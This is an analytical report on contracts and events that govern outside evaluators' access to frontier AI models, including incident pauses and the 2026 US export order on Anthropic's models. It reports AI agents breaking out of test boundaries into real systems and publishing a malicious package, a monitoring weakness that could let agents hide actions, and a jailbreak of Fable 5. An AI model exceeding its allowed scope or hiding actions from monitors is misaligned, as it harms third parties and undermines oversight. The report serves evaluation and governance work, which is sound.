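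Developers want to be able to lock everyone out before they investigate, because they may not yet know how an intruder, or one of their own agents, got through. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave three outside investigators two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. The investigators reported that they had so much material to review that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than human researchers. An evaluator could ask in advance for a minimum period of access after any serious incident, so that it doesn't have to negotiate one while the company is in crisis.

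### Termination for convenience

A termination for convenience clause lets a party end the agreement even if the other side has not breached it. Such clauses are standard in US government contracts. If the notice period is short, the clause overrides most of the other protections the evaluator has negotiated. A four-month agreement that the developer can end on 14 days' notice never guarantees the evaluator more than 14 days of further access.

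The best terms for the evaluator let the developer end the agreement only for listed causes. Failing that, the agreement can bar the developer from ending it without cause during a first period long enough to complete one assessment, and afterwards require notice as long as the longest experiment under way. The evaluator would also keep enough access to finish running tests and write up the results.

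A developer that keeps the right to end the agreement without cause doesn't have to prove that an evaluator did anything wrong, which might require revealing confidential information in a dispute. It can also leave quietly if its strategy changes. Evaluators may want the same right. An evaluator that concludes it can't do credible work needs to be able to leave without a penalty, since its continued involvement might reassure the public more than its findings justify.

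### Security duties

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to try out strict terms in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026. OpenAI accompanied both on site and gave them devices that stayed on the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo's team also works on OpenAI's equipment. It is hard to see how else a company could keep its trade secrets from rivals.

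Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* that outside evaluation must protect both sides' privacy, because evaluators need to keep some test questions hidden. If a developer trains a model on a test, the model's score no longer measures its ability. An evaluator who works on the developer's machines therefore has good reason to get a written promise that the developer won't store its test material or use it in training. OpenAI has granted some evaluators "zero-data retention", which means it keeps no copy of their prompts and outputs.

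Over the life of an agreement, the terms on changing security controls matter most. OpenAI says it continues to update its controls as models and testing needs evolve, and it has good reason to. But if the contract only requires the evaluator to follow the developer's current security policy, the developer can make the work impossible without ending the agreement. The evaluator is better protected if the agreement fixes the controls at signing, lets the developer add new ones for stated threats, and extends the term if a new control stops the work. If one person commits a breach, that person should be replaced and the rest of the team should stay.

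### Publication and redaction

OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers had to submit their work for written approval before publication. Confidential information included the outputs of models that OpenAI had not released by the proposed publication date, so findings about a model that never reached the public could stay secret. It also included the terms of the agreement, so a tester bound by that extract could not have told readers how much it had been unable to see. Another extract lifted the duty of secrecy two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets.

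METR disclosed in its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams "required review and approval of this post". The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and leave the conclusions alone, and METR changed no conclusion because of the review. But OpenAI had "the legal right to block us" from publishing any judgement of risk that rested on confidential material, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR's good experience is evidence of how OpenAI behaved on one occasion, when the findings were fairly reassuring. An understanding that is not in the contract may not survive a damaging report or a change of staff.

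The summer pilot also restricted what the evaluators could disclose. METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI says it has since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. A clause that lets the evaluator return to test each fix would allow that verification and give the evaluator a reason to come back after the term.

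Apollo Research got better terms in November. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and which questions it couldn't assess, and it calls these "meta-transparency" rights. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, although it may say when OpenAI has declined to attest.

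The right to describe limits on access publicly is part of the publication clause, but it also helps access last. Researchers kept access to Codex in 2023 because they could complain in public, and Meinke could also complain publicly in December. The strongest wording gives the developer a fixed number of days to propose redactions, after which the evaluator may publish, and lets a neutral person settle disagreements. Requiring the developer's approval can prevent leaks, which a court can only punish afterwards, but it also lets the developer delay an awkward report until after a launch.

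### Who pays

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in money or API credits, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on an assessment's results. This protects a single assessment, but an evaluator may still worry that it will lose the next contract if its report is harsh, especially if much of its income comes from one developer.

An evaluator with its own funding can negotiate harder on every other clause. One that needs the developer's money can ask for a commitment to the full amount at the start, payable even if the developer ends the agreement early. Computing power needs the same commitment, because cutting it would stop an experiment just as closing the evaluator's account would. OpenAI, for example, has promised Apollo and Transluce the tools and compute for independent tests. A developer that pays in stages can stop spending if the work disappoints, and it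 also keeps some influence over the evaluator.

Goodfire shows how close the two sides can become. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, according to thezvi. Goodfire's work for OpenAI may well be excellent, and it may last longer than the other pilots because OpenAI's researchers use the results themselves. But access that continues because it is useful to the developer is weak support for a public claim of independent review.

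### Remedies

If a developer breaks the agreement, suing for damages would achieve little, because a court would struggle to value in money the evaluator's lost chance to finish a report. A court could in principle order the developer to restore access, but by then the developer may have replaced the model.

Quick remedies agreed in advance are more practical. The agreement can extend the term by one day for each day of lost access, and it can require a named senior person at the developer to answer complaints within a week. It can also appoint an arbitrator who has signed the same confidentiality terms and can look at withheld material. Developers have a reason to refuse an arbitrator, who could order them to open systems they consider too sensitive to share.

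Without such terms, the evaluator's main remedy is to publish what happened. This may carry some weight with OpenAI, which has said publicly, including in ITPro, that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety. A report from Apollo that it couldn't reach a conclusion would do little to support those commitments. No date has been announced for Apollo's final report, so an evaluator in the same position would do well to write a publication date into the agreement.

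## When the developer withdraws access

Developers have withdrawn access because their own systems failed, a test went wrong, the user was a competitor, or the developer was retiring the model. The developer accused the user of breaking a rule only in the competitor's case.

### Faults in the developer's systems

On 19 August 2026, people OpenAI had approved for Trusted Access for Cyber found they had lost access. The page that had confirmed their status now showed an invitation to start verification, and the model they used for security work no longer ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. They had been using a tier called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI had added it nine days earlier to Daybreak, a programme that removes many of the usual filters for security professionals, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

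In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person reported losing access eight days after passing verification on 11 August. Another had held it for more than a month. Several wrote that they had received no email or warning.

OpenAI posted a notice in the same thread saying that a technical issue had ended access for "a limited set of users", who would have to verify again, and that it had emailed them instructions. Verifying again made things worse for some users. One couldn't open the check at all. Another wrote that the identity check succeeded but the system recorded a failure, and that it locked users out permanently after three attempts. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user reports that support staff confirmed the fault and advised a new application, which the system rejected. Staff then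 said they could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result, which they called "definitive".

These are individual accounts, and people who regained access had little reason to post. Neither thread records how the cases ended. The posts agree on the sequence, and OpenAI's notice confirms the first half of it. OpenAI announced plans for stricter screening along with the new tiers, which might explain why people who had passed once now failed, but a broken verification tool would explain it equally well.

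When people lost their status through OpenAI's own fault, OpenAI put them through the same check as new applicants, so they could be refused. Members of such a programme should keep the approval email and a note of the date and account it covers. An organisation with a negotiated agreement can also ask that an earlier approval stand until a person at the developer decides otherwise.

OpenAI can give notice before it changes access requirements. Individual members had until 1 September, about seven weeks after the article reporting the change appeared, to set up a passkey held on a physical device (Mitchell, 2026, *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*). Those who missed the deadline would drop back to the ordinary models.

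### Pauses after incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records for anything similar. That same day it found transcripts in which its model Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the results of the search of 141,006 test runs. Irregular, which builds and runs security tests for AI developers, had supplied exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. In six runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. In one run, it published a malicious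 software package, which 15 real computers downloaded and ran within about an hour.

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of all its unreleased models, so testers unconnected to Irregular had to wait too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from 31 August, announces that outside tests have resumed but doesn't say when. The pause could therefore have lasted up to 39 days, longer than the EU code's 20 business days for an evaluation. Anthropic paused its internal cyber evaluations only "briefly", so outsiders probably waited longer than its own staff. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it also paused some of its own training for several weeks, so it is hard to argue that the incident was a pretext for shutting outsiders out.

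Anthropic asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run the tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that can reach nothing except the model's API, and check this before each evaluation.
- Let the model try to escape from the sandbox first, offline and under close human supervision.
- Confirm that each exercise has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task often looks for a way round it.
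- State in the prompt which targets and actions the model may use, and phrase the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during each run, and end any run that goes beyond its scope.

An evaluator that needs internet access must agree on it with Anthropic, which will consider whether the two of them can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its limits. Anthropic says it follows the same practices itself. These practices seem reasonable given what happened, but a small university team may not have the staff to build live monitoring, so for that team the pause might in effect be permanent. Anthropic also plans companion practices for partners who use Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards, so those partners can expect new conditions on access they already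 have.

OpenAI responded more loosely. In a post of 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two more incidents in which its models had gone beyond their test boundaries. It imposed no new rules in the post, but promised to review its approach to outside testing in the coming weeks, which might lead to rule changes. The review would cover how OpenAI identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees their scope, and assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

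In both of OpenAI's cases, the tester stopped the work. The UK's AI Security Institute had given the models internet access so they could download tools as a real attacker would. It found 19 events that went beyond the test's scope, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. The institute stopped the related evaluations and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. Irregular paused its own tests after finding that an OpenAI model had exploited a real website whose name matched a fictional target. A researcher who relies on someone else's test environment can therefore lose working time even if the developer takes no action.

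The same incidents led to more access for other outsiders. Anthropic was discussing a review in which METR could see all the transcripts and query the models involved. OpenAI (2026) brought in METR and Redwood Research to assess how its agents had behaved at Hugging Face. An evaluator whose ordinary tests have stopped could offer to help investigate the incident.

### Revocation between rivals

Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API at the end of July 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes Wired's report that OpenAI learned its access had been revoked for violating the terms of service. Anthropic objected that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's commercial terms prohibit customers from using Claude to build a competing product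 and, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, from reverse-engineering Claude.

OpenAI replied that it had used the access for benchmarking and safety work, which it called standard in the industry. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept access open for those two purposes. The companies therefore disagreed more about what OpenAI had been doing than about whether safety testing should continue. A request that compares two models' coding ability looks much the same whether the results are used in a safety report or a product plan.

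The two companies were cooperating at the time, having agreed in early summer to run their own safety tests on each other's public models for behaviour such as flattery, self-preservation and a willingness to help with misuse. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, report that they ran the tests with some of the safeguards outside the models switched off. They and OpenAI (2025) both published their findings on 27 August, about four weeks after the revocation. Joint publication shows that the dispute didn't end the cooperation, but it doesn't prove that either company still had access afterwards, because they may have finished testing before the break.

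Each company wanted access to the other's models. Independent evaluators have no comparable access to offer, so they need the protection in writing. An agreement that names safety evaluation as a permitted purpose and describes the kinds of testing it includes would give them something to cite if the developer later called their work competitive. A university group that trains its own models has the most reason to ask for such an agreement, since it can't be sure how a developer would interpret "competing product".

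### Model retirement

Retirement affects every user at once, and the reprieve that researchers won by protesting in 2023 covered only Codex.

Developers have since made more general promises. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This is valuable because nobody can restore a deleted model. But researchers can't use a stored model until the developer loads it onto servers and lets them query it. Neither Anthropic's request form for retired models nor OpenAI's continued offer of an older Rosalind model specifies the last day on which a researcher can run an experiment.

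Investigators may also need an old version to work out why an incident happened. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents happened in April 2026, but the company found it only in late July. Anthropic thinks Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had said that it did have internet access. Testing this requires running the same model again with a changed prompt, and Anthropic has begun experiments of this kind. If it had deleted the model's weights, it would still have the transcripts but could not run these experiments.

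A researcher can ask the developer to keep the model version running until one date, then store it until a later date and rerun an experiment on request. Developers may resist keeping an old model running because it occupies hardware that a newer one could use. Storing it and doing occasional reruns costs them much less.

### Speed against notice and appeal

Developers have a strong case for suspending access immediately after an incident. Claude's malicious package reached 15 computers in about an hour, and continued testing would have risked another such incident. The developer also may not know at first which evaluators are affected. Anthropic, for example, identified all three incidents the day after it stopped the tests. If the developer suspects a user of misuse, advance notice would give that user time to finish.

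A developer may have good reason not to let support staff overturn a failed identity check, since an impostor would try to talk them into it. But then someone else has to be able to correct mistakes, and the users who posted in August could not find such a person.

None of this justifies withholding the reasons for a suspension, and delay in giving them can be dangerous. Anthropic stopped its tests on 23 July but didn't tell Irregular about the incidents until 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during its tests. If Irregular had heard earlier, it could probably have checked its other clients' tests earlier. However, Anthropic may have needed those days to confirm what had happened, and it isn't clear that any OpenAI test was running in the meantime. Evaluators can also be slow. The AI Security Institute detected the activity on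 28 July but didn't tell OpenAI about its model's part until 3 August.

The argument for speed is also weak outside emergencies. A developer knows well in advance that it will retire a model. If it objects to how a competitor is using a model, it can usually give the competitor a week to stop. After a technical fault, it may be safest to leave an account locked for a day or two while a person checks the earlier approval, but a fault is no reason to make the user qualify again.

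A fair arrangement would let the developer suspend access before giving a reason, but require it to explain within a day or two. Someone with the power to reverse the suspension would review it within a week, and the developer would state in writing what the evaluator must do to regain access. Anthropic met this last requirement in August, when it published conditions that gave testers something definite to work towards.

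### Early signs

Some of these withdrawals followed events that an attentive outsider could have noticed:

- Another developer discloses a serious incident. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations two days after OpenAI's disclosure.
- The developer announces a review of outside testing or promises new rules. Partners with Mythos 5 had such a warning on 31 August.
- The programme gets new tiers, stricter screening or a security requirement with a deadline.
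- A successor model appears, or the developer stops mentioning the old one in its documentation.
- The researcher's own institution starts building a model, or goes into partnership with the developer's competitor.
- The account starts to behave differently: the model disappears from a menu, requests that used to work meet refusals, or a page asks the user to verify again.

None of these signs is proof. OpenAI's new tiers preceded the August losses by nine days, but nobody has shown that they caused them. Still, the precautions take little effort. A researcher who sees one of these signs can run the comparison conditions first, so that a half-finished study is still usable, and save outputs with the exact model version and date. The researcher can also ask the developer in writing whether access will continue, since a written answer will help in any later appeal.

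## When a government cuts off access

A developer may have to close a researcher's access even if it wants to keep it open. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic restrict its two newest models three days after their release. Later that month it persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch, and in September it asked both companies to keep new models from British testers. The government issued a formal order only in the June Anthropic case.

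### The June suspension

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary scheme in which the government would test new models early. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reports that the government would have some models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the period as 30 days before general release, cut from 90 after lobbying. In Nextgov's version, an external evaluator might have to wait until the government had finished.

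Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

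The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government and Anthropic disagree about what followed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem.

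At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence for a stated export, without making a general rule. Its main requirement was that Anthropic apply for a licence, "until further notice", before giving either model to any foreign person, wherever they were (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no detailed reasons.

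The ban took effect at once and covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models would keep working.

On Sunday 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington the next day. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access and who would decide. They asked for an answer by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

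On that day Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. There were more than 100, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026), and the government did not reveal how it would vet them. Fable 5 stayed unavailable despite its stronger safeguards, probably because anyone could sign up for it.

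Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The shutdown had lasted less than three weeks. Only US organisations regained access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic kept negotiating with the government over access for the other Glasswing partners.

### Who kept access

Some Glasswing members never lost access to Mythos Preview, the older version that Anthropic had shared in April. Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reports that members were at first unsure whether Lutnick's order covered it. The industrial security company Dragos confirmed that it could still use the model. The order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which seems to be the only reason these members could keep using Mythos Preview, though Anthropic did not explain.

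This was as much luck as protection, since Lutnick could have added the older model in another letter. But it gives researchers another reason to keep permission for an older version.

The cutoff affected government bodies too. Nextgov reported that the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, was using the latest Mythos model and was among those affected. Foreign public bodies fared worse. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was invited to join Glasswing and then told it could no longer have access. It isn't clear which version of Mythos ENISA would have used, so Anthropic may have been applying the order or being more cautious than it required.

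### What Anthropic undertook

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Security researchers who regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July therefore had a model that refused more often than the version they lost on 12 June.

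Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and will assign staff to help with the tests.
- It will notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
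- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard.

Some of this continues work Anthropic was already doing, and the company does not describe the list as a condition of lifting the controls. Lutnick's public explanation was that his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic made all the published commitments. The government did not promise notice, reasons or a deadline for deciding if it acts again.

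There is no standard scale for the severity of jailbreaks, so Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four proposed measures: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first two. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the one exploit demonstration. A shared scale would make an order easier to predict only if the government adopted it.

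### The legal route

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of civilian technology that could threaten national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally a company can look up whether the regulations control its product, but BIS can also impose controls by sending a company an "is-informed" letter. The letter takes effect immediately, without a public consultation, and the government does not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to US companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before introducing a public rule.

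Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. One is a provision of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this provision. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

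These rules cover foreign researchers in US laboratories because releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. Suppose two Canadian researchers work together in Boston, one on a temporary visa and the other with a green card. Under the June letter, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the first use Fable 5, but not the second. Citizenship of a close US ally made no difference, because Lutnick had applied the requirement to every country.

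The colleague with the green card lost access too, but only because Anthropic could not tell the two apart. An access agreement for a small team can avoid that problem if the developer checks each member's status at the start. The developer could then quickly restore access for members whom such an order doesn't cover. Some universities will dislike sorting their staff by nationality, and the check doesn't help the foreign members. For them, the agreement could require the developer to apply for a licence at once, since Lutnick's letter set out how to do so. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), another law firm's note, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

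The second June letter exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and the trusted partners from the ban. Rozenshtein had pointed out on 15 June that the ban could keep some of the engineers best placed to fix the safeguards from accessing the model.

### Is using a model an export?

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things Commerce might control. A model's weights are the easiest to fit within the regulations, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect its employees and hardly any users. Commerce might also control particular outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and some outputs could meet that definition. Access to the running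 model, which is what Anthropic understood the order to cover, is the hardest to fit within the regulations.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access probably isn't an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. In 2016 BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access isn't one, because neither reveals the underlying technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends and receives text but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Mayer Brown adds that BIS said much the same in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website when Lutnick sent his letter.

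The government's best reply is that access could allow distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers let a rival reproduce a model's abilities, access might amount to a slow release of the technology.

The Harvard essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code, which is very hard for people to read. A skilled person can sometimes work back from object code to source code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. The essay argues that if the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make answering prompts one. The analogy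 is good but imperfect, because a distiller can build a model that does similar things without recovering the original. That ability may be what worries the government.

The House's passage of the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 also counts against the government. The bill would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, and members would have had little reason to pass it if Commerce already had that power.

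Just Security accepts that is-informed letters are not new, but calls this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national worldwide. Commerce usually limits such letters to exports to particular buyers. The Harvard essay finds the letter's legal grounds too narrow for its scope, since the military intelligence rule concerns a defined set of countries and Lutnick applied it to every country. Just Security also asks why the government singled out Anthropic, and wants Commerce to state publicly the threat, the remedy and how likely other companies are to receive similar orders.

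The critics seem to have the better reading of "release". The government's theory about outputs is stronger, but according to the Harvard essay, Lutnick's letter targeted the models as a whole and didn't name any controlled item that their outputs would help make. Rozenshtein still called the legal framework "facially plausible", and that might have been enough in court.

### Challenging the order in court

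People usually challenge a federal agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down decisions that are arbitrary or poorly reasoned. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from this review, so a researcher can't win simply by showing that officials misread the evidence or ignored the harm to a study. The researcher can still argue that the government violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

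The second argument is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged Commerce's decision to put it on a trade blacklist. The federal appeals court in Washington refused an injunction, holding that the company had to show that Commerce had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. The government may therefore win with a plausible reading of the statute, even if a judge thinks another reading is better.

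Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. It had been building Fable 5 into its products and employed developers in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use the model. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes Legion's explanation for suing the government rather than Anthropic, which was that Anthropic had "complied with the government's command under threat of enforcement consequences". The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction.

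Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers, a kind of claim that the Act still allows. The House members had asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency consultation and public notice that, on their reading, the Act requires before Commerce identifies an emerging technology for control. A claim that he had not might fit the court's test better, because a skipped step is easier to prove than a wrong reading of "release".

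Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, before a court was likely to have ruled on the order. A short suspension can ruin an experiment and still end before a court can decide whether it was lawful.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government over another measure. It had refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. After contract talks failed, the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who threaten national security. Just Security dates the designation to February 2026, while Wingrove and Metz date it to March. According to Chatham House, Anthropic was the first US company to receive it.

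Anthropic sued over the supply chain risk label, and dozens of scientists and researchers at OpenAI and Google supported it in a joint letter to the court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. The Export Control Reform Act did not govern this dispute, so its bar on ordinary judicial review didn't apply. In March a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction that blocked parts of the designation and a later order to end all government use of Anthropic's products. Such an order would have cut off researchers employed by federal agencies, whatever Anthropic wanted. The government appealed, and the case was ongoing in early July, according to Nextgov.

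The dispute made some people suspect that the June export order was a punishment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by celebrating the order and saying it proved the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. The government also reportedly had no plans to put export controls on other models with similar hacking abilities. But within two weeks it was also restricting OpenAI, which is harder to explain as punishment of Anthropic.

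### The security case

The government had serious reasons to act. The warning came from Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that, according to one official, the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

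Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests for restricting a model. A government can restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools, or it can restrict any model that has a dangerous ability, even if others have it too. Anthropic's defence depends on the first test, since the company says weaker public models could find the same flaws. The strongest argument for the second is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so officials who wait for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may get it too late.

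Reports also suggested that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, though Hoefer notes that the claim came from a single source and that Anthropic said officials never raised it. Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, thinks the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern, or a misguided response to one, but was not a deliberate attempt to cut off Europe (Christakis 2026, in *The Anthropic episode*).

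In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce who ran US export controls, predicted that Anthropic would satisfy the government with better defences, but warned that no such fix is permanent. He was just as worried about overly strict controls, because they cut companies' revenue and push foreign buyers towards other suppliers, as happened with satellites and encryption.

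Anthropic's tests are good evidence that this jailbreak added little. But they can't show that nobody would have found a worse one, and officials had only days to judge, which could justify a short pause. It is harder to see why the order had to cover Anthropic's own engineers, or why the government kept its reasons from the company that had to fix the problem. Dario Amodei had written that same month that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. He also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions, and the June letter included none.

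### The GPT-5.6 request

While Anthropic was negotiating, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the White House, joined the president's science policy office in asking OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of partners before releasing it more widely. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to do so before a launch. A source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

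On 26 June OpenAI announced a limited preview. It said the partners' "participation has been shared with the government", but Wingrove and Metz report that the government had approved them. If OpenAI only shared the list, it still chose the partners itself. Sam Altman evidently thought the government had some say, because he wrote on X that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". He told staff that this was not OpenAI's preferred long-term arrangement.

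OpenAI began talking to the administration about the model before the Anthropic order, so it may have agreed without any threat. Still, by late June it had seen what could happen to a company that refused. Anyone left off the list had no order to challenge and no published criteria to meet.

A suspension clause that lists a legal order among its grounds doesn't cover an informal request from an official. An evaluator can ask for wording that makes this explicit and requires the developer to report any such request. The developer will probably resist, because refusing a request could bring a formal order that affects all its customers. A compromise would let the developer pause access for a fixed number of days after a request, then require it to restore access or produce a legal order.

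### The hold on British testing

In September, the UK's AI Security Institute learned that its access to new American models depended on Washington. Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior official as saying that "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The official said the White House wanted to secure US systems before American partners received the models. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

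The reason is sensible if the models can find weaknesses in government computers. Letting US agencies go first for a short period would give them time to fix those weaknesses. But the institute tests models before release, so a delay of a few weeks can leave it no time to test.

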